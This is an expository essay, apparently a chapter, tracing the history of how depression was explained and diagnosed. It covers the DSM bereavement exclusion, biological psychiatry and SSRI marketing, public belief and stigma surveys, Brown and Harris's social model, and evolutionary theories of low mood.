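DSM-III took context into account in one case. Paula Clayton, a member of the committee, had studied recently bereaved people and found that many met the proposed criteria for depression but recovered fairly soon without treatment. The manual therefore excluded ordinary grief from the diagnosis, a rule that became known as the bereavement exclusion. *The removal of the bereavement exclusion in the DSM-5* (Iglewicz, Seay and colleagues, 2013) describes the version in DSM-IV, published in 1994. In the first two months after a loved one's death, symptoms did not count as major depression unless they were severe. Signs of severity included marked impairment, suicidal thoughts, a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness, psychotic symptoms and slowed movement.

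No other loss ruled out the diagnosis. Tom's five symptoms counted as a disorder in the middle of March because he had lost his job, and would not have counted if his wife had died on 1 March instead. Clayton had seen this problem by 1968, when she and two colleagues suggested in a paper that financial trouble, problems with children or even the death of a president might bring on a similar mild, passing reaction.

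The APA could remove the inconsistency by extending the exclusion to other losses or abolishing it, and the group that revised the mood disorders for DSM-5 chose to abolish it. Its chair, Jan Fawcett, asked in Psychiatric News (2012) where anyone could draw the line between grief and other kinds of stress. Kenneth Kendler, a former member of the group, called the old position "not logically defensible". The group also feared that doctors would overlook depressed mourners at risk of suicide. Ronald Pies, a psychiatrist who defended the change, stressed that losing a loved one does not protect against major depression and often triggers it.

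Opponents accepted much of the same evidence but drew the opposite conclusion. Horwitz and Wakefield had found, with two colleagues, that mild, short depressions after a divorce, a financial disaster or the loss of a job closely resemble those after a death. They argued that all such reactions should therefore be excluded from the diagnosis. As evidence that these reactions were normal, they cited how many people were depressed later. In one national survey, 4.3 percent of people who had gone through a single mild depression after a bereavement were depressed again within three years. The figure was 7.5 percent for people who had never been depressed and ranged from 14.7 to 27.2 percent for those with other histories of depression. In a second survey, over one year, the figures were 3.7 percent after mild grief-related depression, 1.7 percent for people with no history, and 14.4 and 16.2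 percent in the other comparison groups.

These results are strong evidence that a mild depression after a loss has a better outlook than most cases of major depression, but weaker evidence that it is not a disorder. In the second survey, the rate after mild depression was about twice the rate among people who had never been depressed. The difference was not statistically significant, but it might have been in a larger study. The conclusion that mild depression after a loss is not a disorder also assumes that a true depressive disorder tends to come back. By Horwitz and Wakefield's own count, more than half of all diagnosed episodes are the only one the person ever has. They see this as a sign that the diagnosis is too broad, but a defender of the diagnosis could say that recurrence is a poor test of whether someone has a disorder.

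Sabin and Daniels, writing as medical ethicists, argue that the dispute was mainly about values. Both camps would have reassured a person with ordinary grief and treated a mourner with a depressive illness. They disagreed about whether it was worse to miss an illness that might end in suicide or to turn grief into a disease and give people drugs they did not need. Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, feared overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment because he trusted doctors less than Kendler did. Sabin and Daniels would have included bereaved families, grief counsellors and clergy in the decision. According to *The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5* (Zachar, First and Kendler, 2017), the camps also disagreed about which studies were relevant and what a psychiatric disorder is, so including more people might not have settled the matter.

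DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion in 2013. In response to criticism, its editors added a note advising clinicians to use judgment after any significant loss, including bereavement and financial ruin. The note covers Tom for the first time, but it is not part of the criteria, so researchers and insurers can ignore it. The World Health Organization had access to the same research but made the opposite decision for its own classification, the ICD-11. Mario Maj (2020) reports in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* that it requires five of ten symptoms for two weeks and still excludes cases better explained by bereavement.

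### Was the turn a return to science?

The historian Edward Shorter, whom Harrington quotes, wrote in 1997 that DSM-III had redirected psychiatry "towards a scientific course" and that Freud's ideas were "vanishing like the last snows of winter". Harrington says the usual story, in which new biological knowledge drove out the Freudians, is wrong in almost every detail. The drugs that biological psychiatrists praised in 1980 dated from the 1950s, as did much of the laboratory science, and nobody in the 1950s had used them to call for a change of leadership. In her account, the psychoanalysts lost power because they had promised too much and lost the trust of patients, families and insurers. Their biological rivals then took over by appealing to common sense, arguing that because psychiatry is a branch of medicine, mental illnesses must be real diseases.

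The order of events supports her main point. If the drug evidence had been decisive, the turn should have come in the 1960s, when Schildkraut and Coppen were writing. Instead it came after the crisis of the 1970s, and no result from that decade settled the doubts both men had expressed. The leadership changed at about the time the manual appeared. In 1978 Gerald Klerman, who headed the agency above the NIMH, appointed Herbert Pardes as the institute's director and told him to bring it into line with the medical mission of the other national health institutes. Pardes found allies among the families of people with schizophrenia. These families had watched community care fail and had been blamed for the illness.

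But Shorter's view is stronger than Harrington's account suggests. Explicit criteria are a scientific advance even if they reveal nothing about causes, because other researchers can apply them and find faults in them, as happened in the twin study. Diagnosis had also begun to matter for treatment. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, so a doctor who mistook mania for schizophrenia could now deprive a patient of a drug that worked. Both were good reasons for a better manual, but neither was a reason to think that depression is a brain disease. The two ideas became accepted together, although only the need for a better manual had much evidence behind it.

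Researchers have found it hard to establish how much more reliable diagnosis became. They usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two clinicians agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The field trials of DSM-III reported good agreement on the major mood disorders, but they had no comparison group of clinicians using the old manual, so they could not measure the improvement. The DSM-5 trials were more demanding because two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Kappa for major depression was 0.28, with criteria that had hardly changed since 1987. Florian Seemüller (2013), in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, called this result very disappointing compared with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.56 for bipolar disorder. Agreement is usually much better in studies where trained interviewers ask every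 patient the same set questions, so the checklist has probably improved consistency more in research than in ordinary practice.

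## 1980 to 2000: research money, antidepressants and public belief

By 1980 biological psychiatrists had a manual that suited them and an ally, Herbert Pardes, at the head of the NIMH, but they still needed money and public support. The first organised support came from relatives of people with schizophrenia, who founded the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill (NAMI) in 1979. Pardes went to their first meeting. The idea that schizophrenia was a brain disease cleared these families of the blame that psychoanalysts had laid on them. Harrington quotes one relative who said in 1979 that the families wanted "remedicalization". In 1982 the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey's handbook *Surviving Schizophrenia* told families that schizophrenia was "now definitively known" to be a brain disease, and that they should press the government and the profession for biological solutions. NAMI raised money,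 courted the press and lobbied so well that an NIMH official called it "the barracuda that laid the golden egg".

These parents knew a great deal about severe psychosis, but their experience did not show whether Sally's five symptoms after a year without work amount to a brain disease. The NIMH paid for research on both schizophrenia and depression, though, and NAMI came to speak for mental illness in general. NAMI later ran a Campaign to End Discrimination, which taught the public that mental illnesses have a biological basis. Families had first made this argument about schizophrenia, and it was extended to depression without anyone making a separate case.

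### Cuts proposed and cuts enacted

While the families asked for more biological research, the Reagan administration proposed a 1982 budget that would have cut the NIMH's social and psychological research by 50 to 70 percent. A notice to political scientists, *Reagan Administration Proposes Sharp Cut-Back in Federal Support for Social Science Research* (1981), warned that the institute would drop social research, including work on the family and on the effects of separation and divorce.

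Officials then wrote an exclusion into the institute's rules. Genevieve Knezo, an analyst who followed the budget for Congress, quotes the August 1981 wording (Knezo, 1982, *Federal Funding for Behavioral and Social Sciences Research*). The NIMH would not support studies of poverty, unemployment, bad housing, divorce or social class "unless explicitly focused on mental illness or mental health". A sociologist could no longer ask the institute to fund a general study of what a factory closure does to a town, but could still propose to count how many of the laid-off workers had major depression. Social researchers who wanted the institute's money therefore had a reason to adopt psychiatry's categories.

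The Senate Appropriations Committee restored half of the money the administration had cut from the NIMH's research for 1982. It also postponed a decision on ending social research, let some of that research continue, and told the department to justify the change. With a supplementary grant, the institute spent about $103 million on outside research that year. For 1983 the administration again asked for less than Congress would accept.

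| NIMH budget, millions of dollars | 1981 | Proposed for 1983 | Outcome for 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research outside the institute | 109.6 | 99.5 | 106.9 |
| Training of researchers | 18.9 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Training of clinicians | 61.9 | 0 | 21.5 |

Funding for outside research fell by only 2.5 percent in cash terms over the two years, although prices rose by roughly a tenth. Funding for the clinician training programme, which supported psychologists, nurses and social workers as well as psychiatrists, fell by almost two thirds.

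We cannot tell from these totals how much social research the NIMH stopped funding, because the institute sorted most of its budget by disorder. Other evidence suggests that support for social research declined. For 1983, the administration requested more research money for the NIMH and its two sister institutes, mainly for biomedical work, while "phasing down" social research. The House committee wanted the NIMH to support rigorous social research, but the Senate committee told it to emphasise neuroscience, behavioural science, drug research and clinical studies, and left social research off the list. By Knezo's figures, federal spending on social science as a whole fell by 24 percent between 1980 and 1983.

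The administration's budget office held that the social sciences mattered less to the economy than the natural sciences did, and some observers suspected that officials regarded social scientists as liberal reformers. Neither reason concerned depression. The National Science Foundation, which does not specialize in mental illness, also faced proposed cuts of about 60 percent in psychology and the social sciences. Nobody in the dispute had shown that unemployment does not cause depression. Research on social causes lost funding in the early 1980s mostly because of a general quarrel over social science, so the loss is not evidence for or against the social explanation.

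### How depression overtook anxiety

In 1981 the NIMH spent more than four times as much on depression and manic depression as on anxiety disorders. But in the 1950s and 1960s anxiety had been the typical mental complaint, and doctors had considered depression rare. Most people with one condition also have symptoms of the other, so a doctor often has some choice about which to diagnose. If Sally had also been worrying about her rent, a doctor in 1960 might well have diagnosed anxiety and prescribed a tranquilliser such as Miltown.

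Horwitz (2010), in *How an Age of Anxiety Became an Age of Depression*, attributes the change partly to the profession's new demand for specific diagnoses. Psychiatrists had tied anxiety to "stress" and "neurosis", which were too vague to meet that demand. DSM-III then split anxiety into several disorders but put most depression into one, so major depression covered far more patients than any single anxiety disorder. According to Horwitz and Wakefield, experts before the new criteria thought that perhaps 2 to 3 percent of people had a depressive disorder at some time in their lives. The main national survey after 1980 put the figure above 20 percent. A broad diagnosis suited many groups, including clinicians, health agencies, drug companies and patients' advocates. They called depression the common cold of psychiatry when explaining how so many people could have it, but one of the great scourges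 of humankind when stressing how serious it was.

Tranquillisers, meanwhile, had acquired a bad reputation as newspapers and broadcasters spread alarm about addiction to Valium and similar drugs. The historian Edward Shorter thinks this reputation undeserved, because most people who become addicted to these drugs also abuse others. Horwitz explains in *Trends from Anxiety to Depression and Back Again*, a Newswise press release about his article, that the manufacturers put their effort into advertising antidepressants such as Elavil instead of fighting the stigma.

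Drug makers also needed a named disease to get a drug approved. American regulators accept psychiatric drugs almost exclusively for conditions like those in the DSM, according to *Separation of anxiety and depressive disorders*, an article critical of separating anxiety from depression. The diagnosis then guided the prescription, since doctors treat depression with antidepressants and anxiety with anti-anxiety drugs, even when the patients are very similar.

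The dates complicate this explanation. By Newswise's figures, 12 million Americans had a diagnosis of anxiety in 1962 and 4 million had one of depression. By 1975, 13 million had a diagnosis of anxiety and 18 million had one of depression. Depression had therefore overtaken anxiety five years before DSM-III and twelve years before Prozac, so neither can have started the change, though both probably extended it. Anxiety diagnoses did not fall over this period. Some patients whom doctors would once have called anxious must have been diagnosed with depression instead, but on these figures most of the growth in depression added to the total number of diagnoses.

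### Prozac and its advertisements

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Eli Lilly's Prozac in December 1987. It was the first selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) to reach American patients with depression. SSRIs slow the reabsorption of serotonin by nerve cells, much as imipramine does with norepinephrine. Zoloft, Paxil, Celexa and Lexapro followed by 2002. Harrington judges that these drugs generally worked no better than those of the 1950s but had fewer immediate side effects. This benefited patients and made doctors willing to prescribe them to many more people. Research cited in Scientific American's *The Medicated Americans* found that the rate of drug treatment for depression doubled between 1987 and 1997, while the number of psychotherapy visits for it fell. Horwitz estimates that a tenth of the population received antidepressant prescriptions in 2000.

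Companies sold the new drugs with a simple explanation: depression comes from a chemical imbalance in the brain, and the drug corrects it. Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, traced the phrase "chemical imbalance" through the millions of books that Google has scanned. Its use began to rise steeply after the SSRIs arrived. It had not become much more common after Schildkraut's 1965 paper, or during the 1970s, when researchers were measuring these chemicals in patients. Word counts cannot show what writers believed, but the timing suggests that marketing did more than laboratory results to spread the phrase.

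In 1997 the FDA made it much easier to advertise prescription drugs on television by letting commercials mention the main risks and direct viewers elsewhere for the rest. In 2000 the maker of Paxil spent over $92 million on advertising it to consumers. Without adjusting for inflation, that was nearly as much as the NIMH spent on all its outside research in 1983.

Jeffrey Lacasse and Jonathan Leo compared such advertisements with the research literature in 2005. Consumers read, for example, that depression might be related to an imbalance of chemicals between nerve cells, and that Zoloft worked to correct it. Lacasse and Leo knew of no peer-reviewed article that directly supported the claim that any mental disorder involves a serotonin deficiency, and they knew of many that counted against it. The advertisers qualified the first claim with "might" but not the second, even though a drug can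 correct an imbalance only if there is one.

### Psychiatrists and company money

The companies also paid psychiatrists directly. By the late 1980s psychologists and social workers were taking over much of psychiatry's old business, and consulting for a drug company was a welcome source of income. Harrington reports that 273 speakers at the APA's 2008 annual meeting disclosed 888 consulting contracts and 483 contracts for speakers' bureaus, through which companies pay doctors to give talks. That is an average of about five contracts per speaker.

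The people who revised the diagnostic manual had similar ties. Only eight of the 27 members of the DSM-5 task force reported no links with industry. In *Toward Credible Conflict of Interest Policies in Clinical Psychiatry*, Cosgrove and Bursztajn argued that this matters for diagnosis as much as for treatment, since a small change in the criteria can change which drugs doctors prescribe. They wanted to bar panels on which most members had such ties. David Kupfer and Darrel Regier, who led the revision, replied that the argument amounted to guilt by association. They wrote that the industry had paid nothing towards the new manual and that new treatments depend on cooperation between universities, government and companies.

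Kupfer and Regier have a point, because one cannot tell from a contract what its holder would have said or decided without it. The figures also date from about twenty years after Prozac's approval, when the biomedical model was already dominant, so they are better evidence of how company money helped to maintain that dominance than of how psychiatrists came to adopt the model. But they do show that by 2008 many prominent psychiatrists stood to lose income if the model lost favour.

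### What the public came to believe

*"A Disease Like Any Other"?* (2010), by the sociologist Bernice Pescosolido and colleagues, compares American beliefs about mental illness in 1996 and 2006. Interviewers read each respondent one short story about a person whose symptoms met the criteria for major depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. They didn't name the condition, and asked what was likely to be causing the trouble. Respondents could accept several causes. For the person with depression, they answered as follows.

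| Response about the person with depression | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical imbalance in the brain is a likely cause | 67% | 80% |
| A genetic or inherited problem is a likely cause | 51% | 64% |
| These are probably the normal ups and downs of life | 78% | 67% |
| The person should see a psychiatrist | 75% | 85% |
| Unwilling to work closely with the person | 46% | 47% |
| Unwilling to have the person marry into the family | 57% | 53% |

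The share of respondents who both called the problem a mental illness and blamed brain chemistry or genes rose from 54 to 67 percent. Most people thus accepted the biomedical model, but many also accepted the alternative. In 2006, 80 percent accepted a chemical imbalance as a cause and 67 percent accepted ordinary ups and downs, so at least 47 percent must have accepted both. Two thirds of respondents already believed in the imbalance in 1996, the year before the FDA eased its rules for television commercials. Commercials may have strengthened the belief after that.

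Campaigners had expected people to stop shunning those with mental illness once they saw it as a disease. In 1999 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, called scientific research "a potent weapon against stigma". Yet no measure of stigma towards depression fell significantly between 1996 and 2006. In 2006, people who held the biological view had 2.7 times the odds of thinking the depressed person likely to be violent towards others. This does not prove that the biological view causes fear, because respondents were counted as holding it only if they had also called the problem a mental illness. People who judged the case to be serious might have been readier both to use that term and to expect violence.

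*Progress in the Elimination of the Stigma of Mental Illness*, a commentary on these results, describes other benefits of the biological view. Public acceptance of it may have encouraged research funding and laws requiring better insurance cover for mental disorders. People who held the view were also generally more likely to recommend treatment, which could help severely ill people who have put off seeing a doctor.

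Stigma towards depression did fall later. Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018*, added a third round of the survey. Between 2006 and 2018, the share of people unwilling to work closely with the depressed person fell by 18 percentage points, and the share unwilling to have the person marry into the family fell by 14. Most of the growth in biological explanations had come in the previous decade, when stigma hardly moved. A delayed effect is possible, since the youngest generation, which grew up with these explanations, was less inclined to keep its distance than its age alone would predict. But a delayed effect is hard to square with the results for schizophrenia. The public accepted biological causes for it even more widely, but the share who expected violence from the person with schizophrenia rose by about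 16 points between 1996 and 2018.

Surveys in other countries also suggest that attitudes depend on more than beliefs about the brain. In *Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years*, Schomerus, Schindler and colleagues (2022) found that since 1990 Germans had become less willing to deal with people with schizophrenia in six of seven everyday situations, while attitudes to depression had improved somewhat. In England, attitudes to mental illness improved from 2008 to 2019, during the national campaign Time to Change. Ronaldson and Henderson (2026) report in *One year later* that several of these attitudes worsened again after the campaign closed in 2021.

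### Did psychiatrists teach the chemical imbalance?

After a widely publicised review of the serotonin hypothesis in 2022, many patients complained that their doctors and the drug companies had misled them. The psychiatrists Ronald Pies and George Dawson responded in *Serotonin or Not, Antidepressants Work* (Psychiatric Times, 2022), comparing the news to a headline that black bile does not cause depression. They argued that psychiatry as a profession had never put forward a theory that abnormal levels of one or more brain chemicals directly cause depression, and that its academic leaders had worked with the biopsychosocial model for over forty years. They quoted a 1967 article in which Schildkraut and the neuroscientist Seymour Kety warned that a chemical abnormality would not rule out an environmental cause, because experiences in infancy or childhood might produce lasting chemical changes.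 Dawson had also searched thirty years of standard psychopharmacology textbooks and journal articles and found no mention of a "chemical imbalance theory" of mental illness.

Ang, Horowitz and Moncrieff reached a different conclusion the same year. They examined how widely cited reviews and research papers, and influential textbooks, had treated the idea that low serotonin causes depression. Most of the reviews and papers on serotonin supported it. The textbooks were more cautious, but some passages endorsed it without reservation.

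Both sides had a stake in the answer. Pies had been calling the chemical imbalance theory a myth for years, and he and Dawson were answering critics of the serotonin hypothesis who included Horowitz and Moncrieff. Their findings conflict less than their conclusions because they searched for different things. Dawson looked for a theory called "chemical imbalance", a name specialists seldom used, while Ang and colleagues looked for the claim itself. An author can write that reduced serotonin activity contributes to depression, never mention an imbalance, and leave a medical student with nearly the same idea. Pies and Dawson have a stronger case when they say that academic psychiatrists did not explain depression by serotonin alone. They count at least 17 other hypotheses that researchers proposed between 1990 and 2010.

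Neither search covered what doctors told their patients. Schroder and colleagues came closer by surveying students at three American universities in 2022 and 2023. Of those who passed an attention check, 73 percent had heard that a chemical imbalance causes depression. The 1,219 students whose answers the researchers analysed most often said they had heard it from classes, the internet and other media, friends or other people, and healthcare providers. In an older study, most students had named advertisements, so the message seems to have kept circulating after the campaigns that spread it ended.

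Healthcare providers were the only source associated with stronger belief after the researchers controlled for the other sources and for the students' symptoms, treatment and family history. Students who had heard the explanation from a provider scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of belief. The 200 students who named a provider mentioned a "doctor" 105 times, a "therapist" 70 times and a "psychiatrist" only 32 times. Many of the doctors were probably general practitioners, who would not have read the specialist literature that Dawson searched.

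The survey is limited evidence about the 1990s, when most of these students had not been born. It also relied on memory, and students who believed the explanation may have been more likely to remember a doctor giving it. Still, it partly weakens the psychiatrists' defence, because professors may have taught a complicated theory while patients heard a simple one, and the profession had the standing to correct it. Pies did try, but by 2006 four in five Americans already thought a chemical imbalance was a likely cause of depression.

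## 1967 to 2010: the social and evolutionary explanations and why they lost ground

In 1978, two years before DSM-III, George Brown and Tirril Harris published a study of depression among women in Camberwell, a mainly working-class district of south London. It gave the social explanation better evidence than the chemical theories had at the time. Interviewers saw 458 women in 1969 and 1974 and worked out when any depression had begun and what else had happened to each woman in the preceding year. Raters then judged how threatening each event would be to a woman in her circumstances, without considering whether she had become depressed or how she had reacted. Circumstances mattered because, as *A Three-Factor Causal Model of Depression* (Brown, 1985) points out, a pregnancy means something different to a woman whose husband is in prison.

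Only the 16 percent of events that still posed a severe threat about a week later could bring on depression. Most involved a loss, sometimes only of an idea. For example, a woman who discovered that her husband had had an affair the year before might lose the idea she had of her marriage, even if the couple stayed together. Frightening events that soon passed, such as a child's emergency admission to hospital with a very high temperature, made no difference. This is some evidence that faulty memories or sympathetic raters did not produce the result, because such errors should have affected the brief scares too.

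Brown and Harris used the term "provoking agents" for severe events and for grave difficulties, such as bad housing, that had lasted at least two years. During the year, 33 of the 164 women with a provoking agent became depressed, compared with 4 of the 255 women without one. After allowing for coincidence, Brown estimated that provoking agents had helped cause about two thirds of the depressions.

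However, four in five women with a provoking agent did not become depressed, and whether a woman did was strongly related to her social class. In the three months before the interview, 23 percent of working-class women had a psychiatric disorder, nearly always depression, compared with 6 percent of middle-class women. Working-class women had more troubles, but that explained little of the gap. Among women who had both a child and a provoking agent, 31 percent of those in the working class became depressed, compared with 8 percent of those in the middle class.

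Brown and Harris found four vulnerability factors that accounted for most of this difference. They were lacking a confiding relationship with a husband or boyfriend, having three or more children under 14 at home, having no job outside the home, and losing one's mother before age 11. Among women with a provoking agent, 10 percent of those who could confide in a partner became depressed, compared with 26 percent of those who confided in someone else they saw regularly and 41 percent of those with nobody to confide in. For women without a partner to confide in, a job roughly halved the risk.

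Brown argued that a serious loss makes a person hopeless about one thing, and that low self-esteem lets the hopelessness spread to everything else. One woman in a bad marriage and an overcrowded home became depressed four weeks after she heard of her sister's engagement. Brown added that such hopelessness could be entirely realistic. On this view, Sally, the unemployed patient, would benefit most from having someone to confide in and a credible prospect of another job.

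### One set of figures, two conclusions

In *The social causation of depression* (1978), Tennant and Bebbington of London's Institute of Psychiatry reanalysed the published data and could not confirm that provoking agents and vulnerability factors were different kinds of cause. Brown and Harris replied in the same journal, in *Social origins of depression*, that they saw no significant threat to their model. The two sides disagreed because they used different arithmetic, as the figures for women with and without a confiding partner show.

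| Women who became depressed | No confiding partner | Confiding partner | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camberwell, provoking agent | 31.6% | 10.2% | 21.4 points | 3.1 |
| Camberwell, no provoking agent | 3.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 points | 3.1 |
| Eight replications, provoking agent | 35.5% | 14.6% | 20.9 points | 2.4 |
| Eight replications, no provoking agent | 8.2% | 3.6% | 4.6 points | 2.3 |

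The lack of a confiding partner adds about ten times as much risk of depression in a crisis as outside one when the risks are compared by subtraction, which is what Brown and Harris meant by vulnerability. If the risks are divided instead, it triples the risk in both situations and is just one more cause of depression. Tennant and Bebbington used a method based on ratios. More data could not settle the matter, because the replications produced the same pattern. *Life stress, social support and clinical depression* (1993), a reanalysis of the literature, found that the answer depended on the statistical model and favored the models that went against Brown and Harris.

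For anyone who wants to prevent depression, subtracting one group's rate from another's is the better guide. Assuming that a confiding partner does protect against depression, the Camberwell figures imply that 1,000 women in serious trouble would have about 214 fewer depressions if they all had such a partner than if none did. Among 1,000 women without serious trouble, there would be about 22 fewer. But Brown conceded that intimacy is a "soft" measure, and a woman who is becoming depressed may describe her marriage as colder than it was.

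Tennant's editorial *Female vulnerability to depression* (1985) concluded that nobody had replicated the vulnerability model. In *Stressor, vulnerability and depression* (1986), Brown and Harris counted eight reasonably strict replications and said that seven agreed with their findings. Two studies that Tennant had listed as failures showed effects nearly the same size as those in the successful replications, but had too few women to reach statistical significance. *Social factors and affective disorder* (Campbell, Cope and Teasdale, 1983) confirmed the roles of provoking agents and of intimacy among 110 working-class mothers in Oxford. The one exception among the eight was awkward because it came from Camberwell itself, where a team that included Bebbington found that women in trouble became depressed about equally often with or without a confiding partner.

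The rest of the model did less well. In a 1980 survey in Islington, in north London, women with three or more children were at no higher risk than other mothers. Brown and Harris suggested that easier contraception had changed which women had large families, so that the number of children no longer indicated helplessness. That may be true, but an explanation found after a prediction fails is weaker evidence than a prediction that succeeds. Their prediction about self-esteem did succeed. Of 150 Islington women who met a provoking agent during a follow-up year, those who had shown low self-esteem beforehand were nearly three times as likely to become depressed.

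Tennant also cited larger surveys in which stressful events seemed to have little effect. In one of them, events explained 3 percent of the variation in later symptoms, while earlier depression explained 45 percent. Brown and Harris answered that these surveys relied on questionnaires, which treat every pregnancy or job loss alike. They estimated that about 90 percent of life-event studies used questionnaires. Their own method required long training, and Brown wrote that researchers had so far had to visit his team to learn it, whereas cancer researchers could order oncogene probes by post. Questionnaires were easier to use, so they spread further than the better method, and their weak results counted against the social explanation.

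None of this supported a biological cause. Tennant thought that social risk factors acted independently of each other, which is still a social explanation. The two sides were arguing over how social causes combine, while American psychiatry was adopting a diagnosis that left those causes out.

### How social causes became risk factors

Researchers continued to believe in social causes. *Disorder at the Synapse*, a 2025 paper, says that breakups, job losses and money troubles often bring on depression and are more common in poor communities. *Stressors during the prodromal phase of major depressive episode (CHR-D)* cites research that links life events to about 70 percent of first episodes and 40 percent of recurrent ones.

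But the causes now appeared in lists attached to a diagnosis. *Depression*, an overview based on Canadian health surveys, reports under risk factors that women who lacked emotional support had 1.47 times the odds of a later major depressive episode, and those with a previous episode had 2.97 times the odds. Education, employment and low income did not predict depression in general, which is evidence against a simple link between poverty and depression. Yet a separate figure for each factor cannot show that a confidant matters most to a woman in a crisis, which Brown and Harris thought was the most important point.

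Calling a social problem a risk factor rather than a cause also suggests a different remedy. A doctor who learns that Sally is unemployed may watch her more closely for depression and treat it if it develops. Brown and Harris's model suggests that an employer, a housing office or a nursery could help relieve the depression or prevent it.

### Four ideas about what low mood is for

Evolutionary researchers asked why people are capable of such a miserable state at all. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective*, Hollon, Andrews and Thomson (2021) argue that distress can protect, citing an experiment on squid. Researchers injured some squid under anaesthetic and others without it, and six hours later put them in a tank with a hungry sea bass. The squid that had felt the injury began to evade the fish sooner, and more of them survived. The experiment does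 not show what depression protects against, and evolutionary researchers have given at least four answers.

The earliest evolutionary explanation came from the psychiatrist John Price in 1967. Price was working in the emergency clinic of the Maudsley Hospital when he saw a film about long-tailed macaques. The low-ranking monkeys reminded him of his depressed patients, and he thought that if they could talk, they would be queuing at the clinic to complain of anxiety, depression and aches (*Territory, rank and mental health*). Price argued that stable hierarchies need suitable behaviour at every level, including elation in animals that rise and depression in those that fall (summarised in Progress in Mind's *Does natural selection favour depression?*). An animal that loses a fight over territory can leave and try elsewhere, so a brief disappointment is enough. An animal that lives in a group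 has to stay near the winner, which it may have outranked for years. *Rank Theory* describes depression as the long "yielding subroutine" that keeps such a loser from being driven out.

Price's account predicts that depression will follow defeats a person cannot escape, and will lift when the person accepts the new position or gets away. Humiliation and entrapment are among the events that best predict depression, but so are losses and threats of other kinds. In *Neurotic and endogenous depression*, an early letter, Price hoped that researchers would produce a state of defeat in baboons or macaques and compare it with the state of monkeys that had always ranked low. Even if the result had been clear, applying it to Sally would have required further evidence.

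Randolph Nesse, the psychiatrist who arranged Tinbergen's four questions in pairs, focused on effort. He argued in *Is depression an adaptation?* (2000) that pessimism and lack of motivation help when pursuing a major goal is likely to bring danger, loss or wasted effort. He added in *Explaining depression* (2009) that low mood can escalate into clinical depression if a person cannot give up an unreachable goal. On this account, Sally's mood should worsen if she keeps applying for jobs in a trade that has disappeared, and improve if she retrains, even before she finds work.

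In *The Bargaining Model of Depression*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen (2003) accepted that mild depression works like physical pain, but saw no obvious use in severe symptoms such as losing interest in nearly everything. To explain them, he proposed that severe depression resembles a strike. A person stuck in a relationship that works against their interests stops contributing until the others offer better terms. Because stopping also harms the person who does it, the others are convinced that the grievance is real.

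In *Depression as bargaining*, Hagen (2002) tested this on 240 new parents, most of them recruited through websites. Hagen predicted that, among mothers whose pregnancy was unplanned or not fully wanted, those who believed an abortion would have damaged their marriage would be more depressed, because they could not easily have refused the burden of a child. Among 23 mothers who expected less than the maximum damage, those who expected more damage were more depressed, but the 22 who expected the maximum were no more depressed than the others. Pressure from family and friends had no significant effect. When fathers were depressed, mothers reported doing more of the childcare. When mothers were depressed, fathers reported doing more only after Hagen left out those who reported no change, which left 16 fathers, and the result just missed statistical significance. Neither parent did more housework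 when the other was depressed. Even if partners had clearly helped more, this would not have shown that depression is a form of bargaining, since a husband would probably also help a wife with a broken leg.

In *The bright side of being blue* (2009), Paul Andrews and Anderson Thomson proposed that depression helps people think. Their argument had four steps. First, difficult problems that matter for survival or reproduction, often social dilemmas, trigger depression. Second, depression makes people ruminate, or go over the problem repeatedly, and takes away the appetite for food, company and pleasure that might distract them. Third, this analysis often helped our ancestors solve the problem. Fourth, the analysis uses up attention, so depressed people do badly at other tasks, including laboratory tests. Critics of the theory had cited such tests as proof that depression impairs thinking. Andrews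 and Thomson replied that no study had shown that depression impairs people's ability to solve the problem that triggered it.

A team that included Andrews later tested the theory in a Czech psychiatric hospital. *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* (Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues, 2020) reports on 85 depressed inpatients and 49 healthy people over four months. The patients reported more complex problems and thought more about their causes, as predicted, but they spent no more effort than the healthy group on finding solutions. Patients who did more problem-solving in the first week had fewer symptoms in the fifth, but that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put a few unusual cases back into the analysis. Problem-solving also did not predict full remission or simpler problems. All the patients were taking antidepressants, tranquillisers or both,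 which may have hidden a natural recovery.

| Account | Sally's low mood should lift when... | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price | She accepts a lower position or escapes from it | Humiliation and entrapment often precede depression, but so do other troubles |
| Nesse | She gives up a hopeless goal or starts to make progress | Few direct tests |
| Hagen | Other people give her more help | Mixed results among 240 parents |
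| Andrews and Thomson | She has worked out what to do | Weak support for fewer symptoms, none for remission |

Hagen reviewed the field in *Evolutionary Theories of Depression* (2011), 44 years after Price's first paper, and found that the theories fitted the known facts reasonably well but were "largely untested" because researchers had explored few of their new predictions.

### When false alarms pay

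Even if low mood has a function, most episodes of it may do no good. Nesse explains this by analogy with a smoke detector. Suppose that responding to a possible danger does 10 units of harm whether or not the danger is real, and that ignoring a real danger does 1,000. If the danger has probability *p* of being real, ignoring it does 1,000 × *p* units of harm on average, so responding does less harm whenever *p* is more than 1 percent.

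If a danger is 2 percent likely on each of 100 occasions, someone who responds every time loses 1,000 units by responding but avoids, on average, two disasters that would have lost them 2,000 in total. This alarm system leaves them 1,000 units ahead even though 98 of the 100 alarms are false. A clinician who saw only the false alarms would conclude that the system was broken.

The argument works best for responses that do little harm, such as a moment's fright. Someone depressed for months may lose a job or a marriage. If a false alarm does 400 units of harm instead of 10, the danger has to be more than 40 percent likely before the response is worthwhile. So the smoke detector argument can explain why mild low mood is common and often useless, but it does much less to explain long and severe depression. It also makes evolutionary theories harder to refute, since they now predict many episodes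 that achieve nothing. To test them, researchers would have to find out whether low mood comes more readily when persisting would do more harm.

### Illness, or a defence that works?

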